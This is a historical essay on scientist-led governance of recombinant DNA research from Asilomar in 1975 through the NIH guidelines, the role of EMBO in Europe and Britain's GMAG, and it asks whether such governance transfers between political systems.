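# Whether scientist-led governance of a new technology can transfer across political systems

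## The Asilomar model and what it means to transfer it

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, a technique their own field had just invented. It involves joining pieces of DNA from different organisms and copying the result inside a living cell. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of this research, replaced the scientists' recommendations with detailed guidelines and required its grant recipients to follow them. Congress later debated bills on the subject but passed none.

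The result is the best-known case of scientist-led governance, in which researchers in a field define its risks, write the rules and largely judge compliance, without a dedicated statute. Scientists in other countries were taking up the same technique, and their governments could copy the American arrangement, alter it, reject it or pass a law instead. Whether such an arrangement can transfer between political systems depends partly on what it consisted of, and the American one was more complicated than scientists governing themselves.

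### From a letter to federal guidelines

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts DNA with a restriction enzyme, a bacterial protein that breaks the molecule at a particular sequence. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, so a fragment from a toad will attach to a fragment from a bacterium cut in the same way. The biologist joins the foreign fragment to a vector, a carrier such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria keep apart from their chromosome), and puts the combination into a host cell. When the host divides, its descendants all carry the foreign gene. The alarm began because the usual host in the 1970s was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut.

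In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. The worry spread in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer described to a conference on nucleic acids how an enzyme could splice DNA of different origins. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee. The conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the Academy with the request and warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. *Science* published their letter.

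The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily hold off on two types of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry, or new combinations of resistance to useful drugs. Type 2 would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA able to copy itself. The eleven signatories also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), everyone in the field kept to the pause, although some disagreed with it.

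The international meeting was held at Asilomar. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) reports that those present included 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 members of the press and 4 lawyers. Berg settled the invitation list himself. The fullest insider account is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), by the NIH director who issued the 1976 rules. On the third evening, he writes, the lawyers described negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research, and in response the scientists "stiffened their resolve to close ranks". The organisers wrote a statement overnight and put it to a show of hands just before lunch the next day. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Stanley Cohen, who protested that he could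 not support wording he had not seen.

The next day the new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It then spent most of a year writing a permanent version. Most of the letters criticising its July 1975 draft called it too lax. In December the members compared three drafts line by line and voted on each item. Fredrickson took the result to a wider panel that included consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. On 23 June 1976 he released the final text, which was stricter than the Asilomar statement.

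### How the 1976 rules worked

NIH first ruled out some experiments. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists six prohibitions. The first five covered DNA from the more dangerous disease agents and certain tumour viruses, genes for potent toxins, changes likely to make plant diseases worse, any deliberate release of a modified organism, and some transfers of drug resistance. The sixth limited cultures known to make harmful products to ten litres, unless the committee granted an exception.

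Everything else could go ahead under containment, which came in two kinds. Physical containment had four levels. P1 was ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 and P3 added progressively more special procedures and equipment, such as ventilated safety cabinets and rooms at lower air pressure than the rest of the building. P4 required an isolated facility, like those used for the most dangerous germs, that let no untreated air or waste escape.

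Biological containment relied on organisms that would die outside the laboratory. Its levels took the name EK from *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the human bowel. EK1 was the standard strain with suitable vectors. For EK2, a biologist had to disable the host or the vector until laboratory tests showed that the inserted DNA had no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving in a natural environment. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. Every permitted experiment needed a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment, so that if one barrier failed, the other would remain.

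The level rose with the estimated hazard. For "shotgun" experiments, in which a biologist inserts an unsorted mixture of an organism's DNA into *E. coli*, Singer's tables give these requirements:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates, adult tissue | P4 + EK2, or P3 + EK3 |
| Other mammals; birds | P3 + EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates without a potent toxin | P2 + EK2 |
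| Plants without known toxins or disease agents | P2 + EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 + EK1 |

This ranking assumed that animals more closely related to humans were more likely to have genes that would make proteins active in the human body, and more likely to harbor viruses able to infect people. Neither assumption had much data behind it. The committee wrote that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon" but not known. When members disagreed over embryonic tissue from cold-blooded vertebrates, they voted eight to four for the lower level, and Fredrickson let the decision stand.

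Suppose that in early 1977 a university biologist wants to isolate a gene from a chicken. None of the six prohibitions covers her plan. If she starts from the bird's whole DNA, she needs a P3 laboratory and an EK2 host. Only the NIH director can certify a host as EK2, on the committee's advice, and by January 1977 he had certified one bacterial strain with either of two plasmids, and one disabled virus. Her grant application must estimate the hazard and state the containment. Her university's biohazards committee certifies the rooms, procedures and staff training. The scientists who review the application for NIH then judge the hazard for themselves, and NIH staff may not award the grant without a signed agreement to comply.

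She can also lower the requirement by learning more. If she purifies the gene to 99 per cent before inserting it and shows that no harmful genes are present, she may drop one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once she has cloned the gene and characterised it thoroughly, she can ask NIH for permission to continue at P2 with EK1. The scheme was designed to loosen for each experiment as evidence came in, and the committee was to review the whole text at least once a year. NIH relaxed the scheme substantially in later years.

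### Whose rules they were, and whom they missed

This was only partly self-governance. NIH was the main funder of both the conference and the research. A federal official made the final decision, and the penalty for non-compliance was that NIH would refuse a grant or order the non-compliant part of an existing project to stop. The Congressional Research Service (1982) told Congress that the guidelines were not law but that an agency could enforce them on anyone who received its funds.

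Scientists kept the job of judging risk. The principal investigator made the first assessment and colleagues checked it. On the national committee of July 1976, only one member, a professor of government from Texas, was not a scientist. Fredrickson had also considered making the guidelines binding federal regulations, which scientists generally opposed and some members of the public favoured. He put off the question, saying the rules had to change quickly as knowledge changed.

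A penalty imposed through grants affects only people who want grants. Several other federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, soon applied the rules to their own grantees, but the rules did not bind private companies. NIH briefed industry representatives three weeks before releasing the text and hoped that companies would follow it. Teichmann (1983), in *Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research*, reported that the few firms then in the field largely did. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, write that compliance is still compulsory for institutions that take NIH money and voluntary for companies that do not.

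However, commercial interest was present from the beginning. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause and three months before Asilomar, and that Berg knew of the effort. Boyer's company Genentech followed in 1976. Yi also points to a breach of the rules at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene. This is only one case, but university laboratories were where the rules were supposed to work best.

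The organisers had also narrowed the subject to accidental infection and escape. Grace notes that they explicitly excluded the genetic engineering of humans and military uses from the programme. An activist group called Science for the People sent the conference an open letter, signed by working molecular biologists, which said that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". The conference did not formally discuss it. Narrowing the agenda probably made agreement possible in three and a half days, because a microbiologist could claim to know more than a legislator about containment, a claim that would be much weaker for eugenics or weapons.

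### What could travel

Transfer means that one country takes up an arrangement made in another, either the text of its rules or its provision for who decides. Political scientists have studied the general process since the 1990s as "policy transfer". David Dolowitz and David Marsh, who gave the field much of its vocabulary, distinguish what governments borrow (goals, instruments, institutions, ideas) from how closely they follow it, from outright copying to loose inspiration. In 1992 Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. He argued that officials turn to such people for advice when a problem is technical and uncertain, and that if members of one network advise several governments, those governments' policies tend to converge. Molecular biologists in 1975 fit the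 description well. They knew one another, trained in one another's laboratories and had just reached a common position on a danger nobody could measure.

The American arrangement had four parts, and they do not travel equally well:

- **The rule text.** Any government can translate the P levels and the containment tables, and NIH meant foreign organisations to use them. Fredrickson hoped that "at least very similar guidelines" would apply in the rest of the world.
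- **The expert committee.** This needs a ministry or research council willing to house it and to accept its advice.
- **The funding sanction.** It depends on a public funder large enough that few laboratories can do without it. NIH had a little reach abroad, because it applied its rules to foreign projects that it paid for, although by 1980 it could waive them where the host country had rules of its own.
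- **The claim that scientists should decide.** No document can deliver this. Officials, and in the end voters, have to accept it.

A government can therefore copy the American containment tables word for word but reject the American political arrangement by giving the decisions to a labour inspectorate. Similar rules do not prove transfer either. A British working party reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, and also concluded that the research should continue with precautions. To show transfer, one has to identify the people or documents that carried the arrangement from one country to another.

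Three outcomes follow from this. *Adoption* means a country takes up scientist-led governance, including the rule that researchers decide. *Resistance* means it rejects or alters the arrangement, for instance by including trade unionists alongside the biologists. *Replacement* means a country adopts the arrangement and later replaces it with a statute. A country can go through more than one of these, so the date of each change matters as much as its direction.

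### Three conditions that could be wrong

Three conditions might plausibly explain why the arrangement would take hold in one country and fail in another, and each can be tested against the historical record.

The first is trust in scientists. The claim is that a country adopts and keeps scientist-led governance only if officials and the public believe that researchers can judge the danger and will report it honestly. A country that openly distrusted its biologists but left them in charge for decades would count against this claim, as would one that trusted them and legislated anyway. The evidence for trust must be independent of the outcome, such as opinion surveys, earlier scandals, or whether anyone demanded outside members on the committees, because inferring trust from the fact that a country kept its guidelines would be circular.

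The next condition is the absence of industry stakes, meaning that firms have little money or market position that depends on the rules. A funder cannot withdraw a grant from a company that never had one, so a statute should replace the arrangement as commercial work grows. Guidelines that survived alongside a large biotechnology industry would be evidence against this, as would a statute passed before any firm was using the technique. The American case already counts against the strict version, because a patent application was on file before the conference opened, so stakes were not absent even at the start. The claim is more defensible if it requires only that the stakes be too small or too scattered for firms to fight over the rules or want the certainty of a law.

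The remaining condition is weak mass politics. The claim is that scientists keep control while parties, movements, unions, local voters and courts leave the subject alone, and lose it once pressure from these groups reaches the people who write the rules. Scientists' guidelines that lasted in a country with sustained protest would contradict this claim. A statute drafted by civil servants without a public campaign would show that scientists can also lose control for other reasons.

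These conditions are hard to separate within any one country. Companies, protest and doubts about scientists' motives can all grow as a technology leaves the laboratory, and each can strengthen the others. For example, a biologist who owns shares in a firm is easier to distrust. Countries where only one condition changed are therefore better evidence than countries where all three changed together. A government might also keep loose guidelines for a reason unrelated to these conditions. Biologists learned during the later 1970s that many of the feared accidents were unlikely, so the government might have stopped worrying. To distinguish this explanation from trust, one has to look at countries that had the same reassuring evidence but still passed a law.

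## How European biologists carried the American rules abroad, 1974 to 1980

The people who carried the American rules abroad are easiest to trace in Western Europe. Most of them belonged to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association that elite biologists founded in 1964 to keep their field from falling behind its American counterpart. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) follows EMBO members' letters, minutes and interviews from the first warnings onwards.

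EMBO had an unusual relationship with governments. In 1969 twelve Western European states signed a treaty creating the European Molecular Biology Conference (EMBC), an intergovernmental body that paid for fellowships, courses and workshops and left EMBO to run them. Governments were therefore entrusting public money to a private organisation of scientists well before the 1974 moratorium. This is some evidence that they trusted scientists regardless of how the safety rules turned out, although trusting biologists to pick good research fellows is different from trusting them to judge a danger. The EMBC also paid to plan the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), a shared research centre in Heidelberg that was legally established in July 1974, the same month as the Berg letter.

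### From Asilomar to an airport hotel

European biologists heard about the hazards early. Berg described his SV40 work at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, and about eighty people sat up until midnight arguing about the risks. In May 1974 Daniel Nathans, a signatory of the Berg letter, told an EMBO workshop in Ghent what the letter would ask for. David Baltimore, another signatory, did the same soon afterwards at Cold Spring Harbor in New York. Two members of EMBO's council, Charles Weissmann of Zurich and Lennart Philipson of Uppsala, were in that audience, and both wanted to use the new technique. On 7 June, several weeks before the American letter appeared in print, they wrote to John Kendrew, EMBO's secretary general, asking EMBO to consider safety recommendations and special laboratories.

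Kendrew was slow to respond, but in July he offered Berg EMBO's help with the planned conference. Berg wrote that he was "desperately" short of organisers from Europe, and the Cambridge molecular biologist Sydney Brenner joined his committee. In December the EMBC set aside about $6,000 for travel. Kendrew thought the money also mattered politically, because it was the first time European governments had taken any part in the conference. Berg did not want official delegations, so he and Kendrew agreed to pay for about half a dozen people they both considered suitable. EMBO sent five and told them to report back. In all, 35 European scientists went to Asilomar, more than half of them EMBO members.

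John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, wrote a first report with some of the others on the last day. The delegation presented its official version to the EMBC governments on 3 July 1975. This version recommended that European scientists use the Asilomar report and the British working party's January 1975 report as interim guidelines, and that EMBO set up a standing advisory committee on recombinant DNA. The governments unanimously agreed to the committee, but the British delegation secured a condition that it deal "only with the operational and technical aspects" and leave regulation and legislation to national governments.

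The new committee consisted mainly of the people EMBO had sent to Asilomar. The one addition was Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections. Fredrickson recalls that Anderson had complained in *Nature* that the Berg letter was pompous, and that he never softened his criticism of the conference. Tooze and Brenner had been following the meetings at which the NIH advisory committee drafted its guidelines, including the final meeting in La Jolla, California, in December 1975. Tooze sent his colleagues a summary of the draft and told them that many of the smaller European countries were waiting for EMBO's opinion of it.

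The committee first met on 14 and 15 February 1976, at a hotel at Heathrow Airport. It proposed that Western Europe adopt the NIH Guidelines, except for Britain, which was preparing its own scheme. The Guidelines would not be issued for another four months. The members reasoned that all estimates of the risk were mostly conjecture, so a separate European text would only replace one set of guesses with another, and the American set was at least internally consistent. Hans Zachau of Munich argued that European countries could not arrive at substantially different rules anyway.

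The committee also admitted that the American text was weak on implementation, but it could do little about this because European laboratories got most of their money from their own governments and research councils. Each country therefore had to find its own way to enforce the rules.

### The same people on several committees

EMBO's committee had no authority over anyone, and its influence came largely from where else its members sat. Many of them also belonged to the national committees that advised their own governments on recombinant DNA. A biologist could help write a recommendation at Heathrow and then, as a national expert, advise a ministry to accept it. Several held international positions as well:

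| Member of EMBO's committee | Other positions |
|---|---|
| John Tooze | Executive secretary of EMBO; recombinant DNA committees of the European Science Foundation and the International Council of Scientific Unions |
| Hans Zachau | West German delegate to the EMBC; European Science Foundation committee |
| Sydney Brenner | Organising committee for Asilomar; medical research advisory committee of the World Health Organization |
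| Ephraim Anderson | The same World Health Organization committee |
| Ken Murray | International Council of Scientific Unions committee; later head of the containment laboratory at EMBL |

In April 1976 the Dutch national committee asked EMBO's committee for advice on an experiment that Richard Flavell of the University of Amsterdam wanted to do. It was the first such formal request from any country, and Tooze warned the members that their credibility in the Netherlands would depend on the answer. EMBO also helped spread laboratory practice. In late 1975 Anderson taught six researchers in London, including Weissmann, how to handle dangerous microbes.

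These networks fit Haas's account of an epistemic community, but they also make it hard to count independent opinions. If five national committees favoured the American rules, five groups might have examined the evidence separately, or some of the same people might have given their opinion more than once.

### Fear of falling behind

European biologists had a shared interest as well as the shared beliefs that Haas emphasised. The 1974 moratorium alarmed many of them because American laboratories already had the technique working. Weissmann told an interviewer in 1975 that a colleague suspected the Americans of running a "closed shop", in which they would keep exploring their own first results while the moratorium stopped others from starting. Weissmann did not say whether the suspicion was fair, but in a letter to Kendrew in July 1974 he had complained that a fairly small group of colleagues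 had "banned" experiments of great scientific interest.

EMBO's members wanted Europe and the United States to have the same rules, at the lowest level of strictness they could defend. Stricter rules in Europe would delay European laboratories, while obviously looser ones could lead critics to accuse the scientists of recklessness and might make collaboration with American laboratories harder. The minutes of the February 1976 meeting describe the NIH Guidelines as "the upper limit of stringency necessary". A few days later Weissmann wrote to DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science, that EMBO would think the evidence did not justify any further tightening.

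NIH was still finishing the text, so this put pressure on the American rules as well as endorsing them. The journalist Nicholas Wade reported in April 1976 that EMBO had something like a "veto power", and opponents of the research quoted his article that summer at public hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Cassata and de Chadarevian also conclude that EMBO influenced the drafting, but they do not identify a provision that NIH changed as a result, and the published guidelines were still stricter than the Asilomar statement. It seems safer to say only that NIH knew what its European colleagues would accept.

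Rules that required special laboratories also disadvantaged countries without them. The catalogue of Kendrew's papers at the Bodleian Libraries records that the Asilomar delegation asked for a containment laboratory at EMBL "meeting the most stringent specifications". Kendrew had resisted the idea in 1974 because it would cost more and distort a research plan centred on molecular structure. By November 1975 he was proposing a separate 700-square-metre building costing about $2 million. Britain had offered its Microbiological Research Establishment at Porton Down, but most delegates did not want to start a European programme at a defence establishment.

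The containment building in Heidelberg was finished in November 1977. Laboratory managers appointed a biological safety officer at the end of that year, partly to reassure an increasingly worried local press, and work at P3 began in early 1979. By then West Germany was relaxing its rules and other countries had built their own P3 laboratories. Cassata and de Chadarevian report that by November 1980 nobody had asked to use the facility at P4, the highest containment level, although it was crowded with people doing other recombinant DNA work.

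EMBO also had an institutional reason to help national agencies. Its funding agreement with governments was due to run out in 1980, and when its leaders asked for a renewal, they cited the recombinant DNA committee as an example of what EMBO could do for those agencies. These motives did not depend on a biotechnology industry. Kendrew's proposal for the containment building did mention insulin, growth hormone and better crops, but Weissmann was worried about competition for discoveries. The people writing the rules could therefore have something to gain from them even when industry had no stake, which is one of the three proposed conditions for transfer.

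### A rival recommendation

In the summer of 1976 Britain published its own code, which required stricter physical containment than the American rules. It left case-by-case decisions to GMAG, a national group that included representatives of laboratory workers and the public. European governments now had two models to choose from, which differed in their containment requirements and in who took part in decisions.

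EMBO's committee compared the American rules and the British code in detail in September and decided to leave the choice to each country. That autumn the European Science Foundation (ESF), which national research councils and academies had set up in 1974, recommended the British code. The ESF was competing with EMBO to become the main European adviser on the subject. Tooze and Zachau sat on both organizations' committees, so overlapping membership did not guarantee support for the American rules.

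The two organisations then competed over which should coordinate policy. The EMBC's secretary general, Arthur Rörsch of the Netherlands, proposed turning EMBO's committee into the leading advisory body for Western Europe. The British delegation preferred the ESF and was willing to treat EMBO's committee only as a "repository of scientific and technological wisdom". The EMBC postponed the question, and in January 1977 the ESF created its own liaison committee, with representatives from NIH and the Canadian Medical Research Council as well as EMBO. EMBO's committee became its technical adviser.

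No single European standard came out of this. In *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, Russell (1984) examined 32 states and eleven international organisations and found that other countries often borrowed and modified the American and British schemes. Russell also found that scientists, who were well organised internationally, generally kept the most influence despite the political controversy. These findings suggest that the text of the rules varied more between countries than the reliance on expert advice did.

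### Relaxing the rules on both sides

From 1977 the main question was how far to relax the rules. According to Fredrickson, a conference that year at Falmouth, Massachusetts, led scientists to conclude that there was no serious risk of *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory host, turning into a dangerous gut pathogen. NIH was already proposing to revise its guidelines when EMBO's committee met in November. The committee recommended relaxing the rules significantly, especially for work with K-12, and criticised the American requirements for viral DNA in particular.

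By December a French research agency had drafted guidelines with containment levels close to EMBO's recommendations. The French control commission and EMBO's committee also approved an experiment in which Philipson and Pierre Tiollais of the Pasteur Institute put pieces of DNA from an adenovirus, which infects the respiratory tract and other tissues, into bacteria under P3 conditions. The United States allowed such work only at P4. Philipson was a founding member of the EMBO committee, which makes its approval weaker evidence that the experiment was safe.

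The French draft was effective evidence of competition, though. NIH received it before its public hearing on 16 and 17 December 1977. Tooze travelled to Washington to argue at the hearing that the American rules for viruses were too strict, and the *New York Times* reported that European laboratories were already doing studies that American ones could not. The fear of falling behind foreign competitors, which European biologists had used to get American rules adopted at home, could now help to loosen the rules in the United States.

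NIH agreed to hold a joint workshop with EMBO on viral DNA, and it took place at Ascot, west of London, from 27 to 29 January 1978. Tooze organised it with Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, two NIH scientists who were running their own risk experiments. They invited virologists from seven countries but did not officially invite GMAG. The participants concluded that cloning viral DNA was no more dangerous than working with the infectious virus or its DNA or RNA, and in most cases less dangerous. They recommended much lower containment for most viruses.

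Tooze explained the reasoning in recollections published by EMBO. Complete virus particles have evolved to infect cells, and virologists were already handling tubes full of them. A piece of the same virus's DNA inside a plasmid in *E. coli* lacks the machinery that gets the virus into a cell, so it should be safer. He thought that if this was true of viruses, it was hard to see why DNA from other organisms should be more dangerous.

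This argument did not depend on a new discovery. Fredrickson records that at Asilomar in 1975, all but one member of the working group on viruses first recommended treating most such experiments like ordinary work with moderate-risk tumour viruses. The group added a requirement for biological containment the next day. Ascot brought policy closer to the majority's first recommendation. The record supports reading this either as experts correcting an overcautious rule or as the people who wanted to do the experiments finally getting their way.

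In May the ESF's liaison committee endorsed the Ascot conclusions, and in December 1978 NIH included them, with a few changes, in its revised guidelines. The revision also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, whereas in 1976 researchers had to justify using less containment. EMBO's committee immediately endorsed the new text for Western Europe.

Tooze called Ascot a turning point and had no doubt that EMBO had influenced NIH. He also remembered that the Americans "came anxious" to use the meeting to dismantle their own rules, which suggests that EMBO helped NIH do something it already wanted to do. He misdated the meeting to March, so his memory is not reliable on every detail. EMBO probably had the most influence on viruses, where it had asked for the expert meeting, and less on K-12, where American scientists had reached the same conclusion themselves.

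### The polyoma test

EMBO's committee had also planned an experiment to measure one of the feared risks directly. At its first meeting it chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. The plan was to join the virus's DNA to a plasmid, put the plasmid into *E. coli*, introduce the bacteria into mice and see whether the animals became infected. Weissmann told NIH that such experiments were urgent because nobody had objective data. EMBO's members also hoped the results would justify fewer restrictions, but a clear infection would have been very hard for them to dismiss.

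The work took two years. GMAG had to approve the protocol. The scientists worked with the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London and did the hazardous part under high containment at Porton Down. Michael Fried, Weissmann, Murray, Tooze and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 1979. They had attached polyoma DNA to either a plasmid or the DNA of a bacterial virus, then compared how well the combined molecules and polyoma DNA alone infected cultured mouse cells. None of the combined molecules was as infective as polyoma DNA alone, and most were much less so.

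This result supported the argument made at Ascot that joining a virus's DNA to a bacterial carrier makes it less dangerous. The experiment was narrower than originally planned. It covered only one virus, and a test on cultured cells does not show what would happen if living bacteria carried the DNA into an animal's gut. The result was also published after NIH had relaxed the rules. The committee had received progress reports, but the published result could only confirm a decision that scientists and officials had made on other grounds.

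### Advice against new laws

The committee met in Geneva in February 1980 and called for a "radical simplification" of the guidelines. It held that most experiments carried insignificant risk and that only a very few still needed special treatment. It wanted European countries to follow American relaxations quickly, because stricter rules would put their molecular biologists "at a disadvantage". It was particularly worried about the Netherlands. It also advised against a new British method of calculating risk devised by Brenner, who was by then no longer listed as a member, and opposed new national laws written specifically for recombinant DNA, which West Germany and Denmark were considering.

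EMBO's members acted quickly on guidelines. They proposed the 1976 NIH rules for Europe before NIH had issued them and endorsed the 1978 revision in the month it came out. They could do this because guidelines needed the agreement of research agencies and expert committees, where they or their colleagues already sat. They had no such position in the parliaments that would have to pass a law, and the governments had reserved legislation for themselves when they approved the committee in 1975.

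At the European level, advice from scientists may have helped to postpone a law. In December 1978 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Community, proposed a directive that would have obliged member states to align their national rules. In 1980 it replaced the proposal with a non-binding recommendation, though it remained free to propose a directive again. The European Commission (1980) explained that the directive had reflected earlier uncertainty about how serious the risks were, and that it changed course after consulting national experts and representatives of the ESF and EMBO. Since all of them had access to the same reassuring evidence, it is impossible to tell how much EMBO contributed to the change.

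## Britain and France adopt different versions, 1974 to 1984

Britain and France both allowed research to continue under graded containment, but EMBO's committee left enforcement to each country, and the two took nearly opposite approaches. Britain gave trade unionists, managers and members of the public seats alongside biologists, and used workplace safety law to extend oversight to companies. France left the decisions to a commission under its state research agency, wrote milder rules and passed no law.

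### The safety law Britain already had

Britain was reorganising workplace safety just as the recombinant DNA controversy began. In 1970 the Labour government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, a trade unionist and politician, to look into accidents at work, which were killing about 1,000 people a year. In 1972 the committee blamed apathy among employers and workers and proposed that they take more responsibility for safety, in universities and research institutes as well as in industry. Parliament put many of the committee's proposals into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Earlier laws had mainly covered factories, but the new one applied to all employers. Parliament also created a Health and Safety Commission to propose regulations. Inspectors from the Commission's operating arm, the Health and Safety Executive, could prosecute.

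In March 1973, a technician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine caught smallpox. Doctors suspected meningitis or glandular fever and put her on an open ward, where two visitors caught the disease and died. Two official inquiries followed, and the second led to an expert group that advised on dangerous germs. Huzair (2020) argues in *Risk and regulatory culture* that this history explains why British policy focused on the danger to laboratory staff, while Americans argued about epidemics.

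Huzair also argues that British regulation grew out of these domestic events rather than simply following an American lead. The argument is convincing for the safety institutions but less so for the decision to regulate recombinant DNA. Taylor, writing as a Health and Safety Executive official, recalls in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* that the British research councils set up a review within a month of the Berg letter, and that the Medical Research Council told its staff to observe the American pause.

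### From Ashby to Williams

Lord Ashby, a botanist and former vice-chancellor of Cambridge, chaired the review. His working party of senior scientists included several EMBO members. Sydney Brenner gave it written evidence while helping to organise Asilomar, and Cassata and de Chadarevian found that he kept Berg informed of its progress. In January 1975 the members reported that the dangers now seemed smaller than some had originally believed, and recommended that the work continue under voluntary controls.

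In August 1975 the government appointed a second working party to write a code of practice and plan a national advisory service. Its chairman was Robert Williams, a bacteriologist who directed the Public Health Laboratory Service. The government promised in Parliament that management and unions would have a full chance to comment (Hansard, 1975).

That was not enough for Doug Hoyle, a Labour MP, who asked in December 1975 why the working party had no trade unionists, and in particular nobody from ASTMS, a union for scientific and technical staff. The education secretary, Fred Mulley, replied that the government had wanted "a small expert Working Party, not representatives of any particular interests". He also refused to add union members at that stage, because this would delay the group's work and change its character (Hansard, 1975).

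The working party published its code in August 1976. It set four levels of containment and required every experiment to have precautions at least as strict as those for work with common disease germs. Whereas NIH assigned most experiments to a level in advance, Williams and his colleagues wanted a national group to judge each proposal, so that its decisions would build up into something like case law. They also wanted every institution to have a biological safety officer and a safety committee, and they emphasized training laboratory staff more than NIH did. The European Science Foundation liked the flexibility of the British code, which it recommended.

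On the same day, the Health and Safety Commission published its own draft regulations, which defined genetic manipulation so broadly that they covered traditional methods geneticists had used safely for years. Huzair quotes a *New Scientist* article that described "unmistakable gloom, anger and fear" among researchers. According to the article, the draft's author seemed not to know what genetic engineering was. Compulsion was probably not the main objection, because Williams's group had itself recommended making notification a legal duty. The final regulations were closer to Williams's proposals.

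### How GMAG reviewed an experiment

The national group that Williams had proposed, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), first met in December 1976. Its chairman was Gordon Wolstenholme, director of the Ciba Foundation, a scientific charity set up by a Swiss drug company. Hansard (1976) lists thirteen initial members, including the production director of the drug company Beecham and a man from the laboratories of the chemical company ICI. The government had not yet appointed anyone to represent employees, so industry had seats before the unions did.

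Teichmann quotes GMAG's membership from its first report, published in 1978. Eight members were scientific and medical experts, and five, including the chairman, represented the public interest. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, nominated four more. The other two represented management. The Confederation of British Industry (CBI) chose one and the university vice-chancellors chose the other. Huzair counts one fewer public member and one more for management. On either count, scientific experts held fewer than half of the 19 seats, whereas the American committee had only one non-scientist in July 1976.

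Suppose the biologist who wanted to isolate a chicken gene had worked in Britain in 1977. Her institution's safety committee would have considered her plan, and GMAG would then have assessed it and advised her on its category and the precautions to take. Union nominees might have wanted to consult the people they represented before GMAG gave its advice, and Wolstenholme tended to wait for them. This process was slower than looking up the required containment in an American table, but it could take account of details that a table would miss.

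GMAG had a broader membership than Asilomar, including trade unionists, but like Asilomar's organisers it largely limited its agenda to containment. Mark Richmond, a bacteriologist on the group, told a House of Commons committee in 1978 that its members had agreed early on not to consider the scientific merit of proposals or "the social ramifications of the science". Huzair quotes a report that the MPs were "visibly shaken".

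### How safety law reached companies

GMAG could only advise at first. Its advice gained legal weight on 1 August 1978, when regulations under the 1974 Act came into force. Taylor explains that the Act already required employers to protect workers and the public as far as was reasonably practicable, which meant weighing the cost and trouble of a precaution against the risk. The new regulations required anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify both GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive. Inspectors could then use GMAG's guidance as the standard for judging whether an employer had met its duty under the Act.

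A company that ignored GMAG could therefore face prosecution, even though GMAG had no power to punish anyone. The American guidelines did not bind companies, but Britain could do so without a dedicated statute because its new regulations rested on a general workplace safety law.

The regulations covered the creation of a modified organism but not its later use, for example in large-scale production. When the MP Leo Abse asked about this gap, the minister replied that the 1974 Act already protected people against hazards from the products (Hansard, 1978). Companies also notified the government of large-scale work under a voluntary arrangement, which new regulations made obsolete in 1989.

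Companies were worried about their secrets even before notification became compulsory. Some GMAG members worked for or advised possible competitors, and Teichmann reports that most members intended to share what they learned with the people they represented. On 16 December 1977 the group adopted a special procedure for a six-month trial. If the chairman agreed that a proposal was commercially sensitive, it would go only to members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a declaration of confidentiality.

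The TUC nominees abstained from the vote and did not immediately sign. Arthur Lewis, an MP, accused Wolstenholme of banning them. Shirley Williams, by then education secretary, answered that the full group would still consider most proposals and that the TUC had not complained to her (Hansard, 1978). Under the procedure, however, union nominees could examine the most commercially important work only if they accepted industry's terms.

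The Official Secrets Act also bound GMAG's members until July 1978. After that, a section of the 1974 Act allowed them to disclose the group's business if health was at risk, which gave union nominees a lawful way to warn workers. Teichmann considered the confidentiality system relatively successful, but its main problem was that so many experts withdrew over conflicts of interest that the group often lacked the expertise it needed. Commercial interests were thus weakening scientists' role in GMAG as well as the unions'.

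### The Brenner scheme and the end of GMAG

In 1978 Brenner proposed a different way to choose the level of containment. Safety guidance from the University of York, which no longer accepts the method, describes it as assigning probability ratings to three things:

- **Access** is the chance that the organism or its DNA will get into a person and reach cells it could harm.
- **Expression** is the chance that the inserted gene will be active and make its protein.
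- **Damage** is the chance that the protein will cause harm once it is there.

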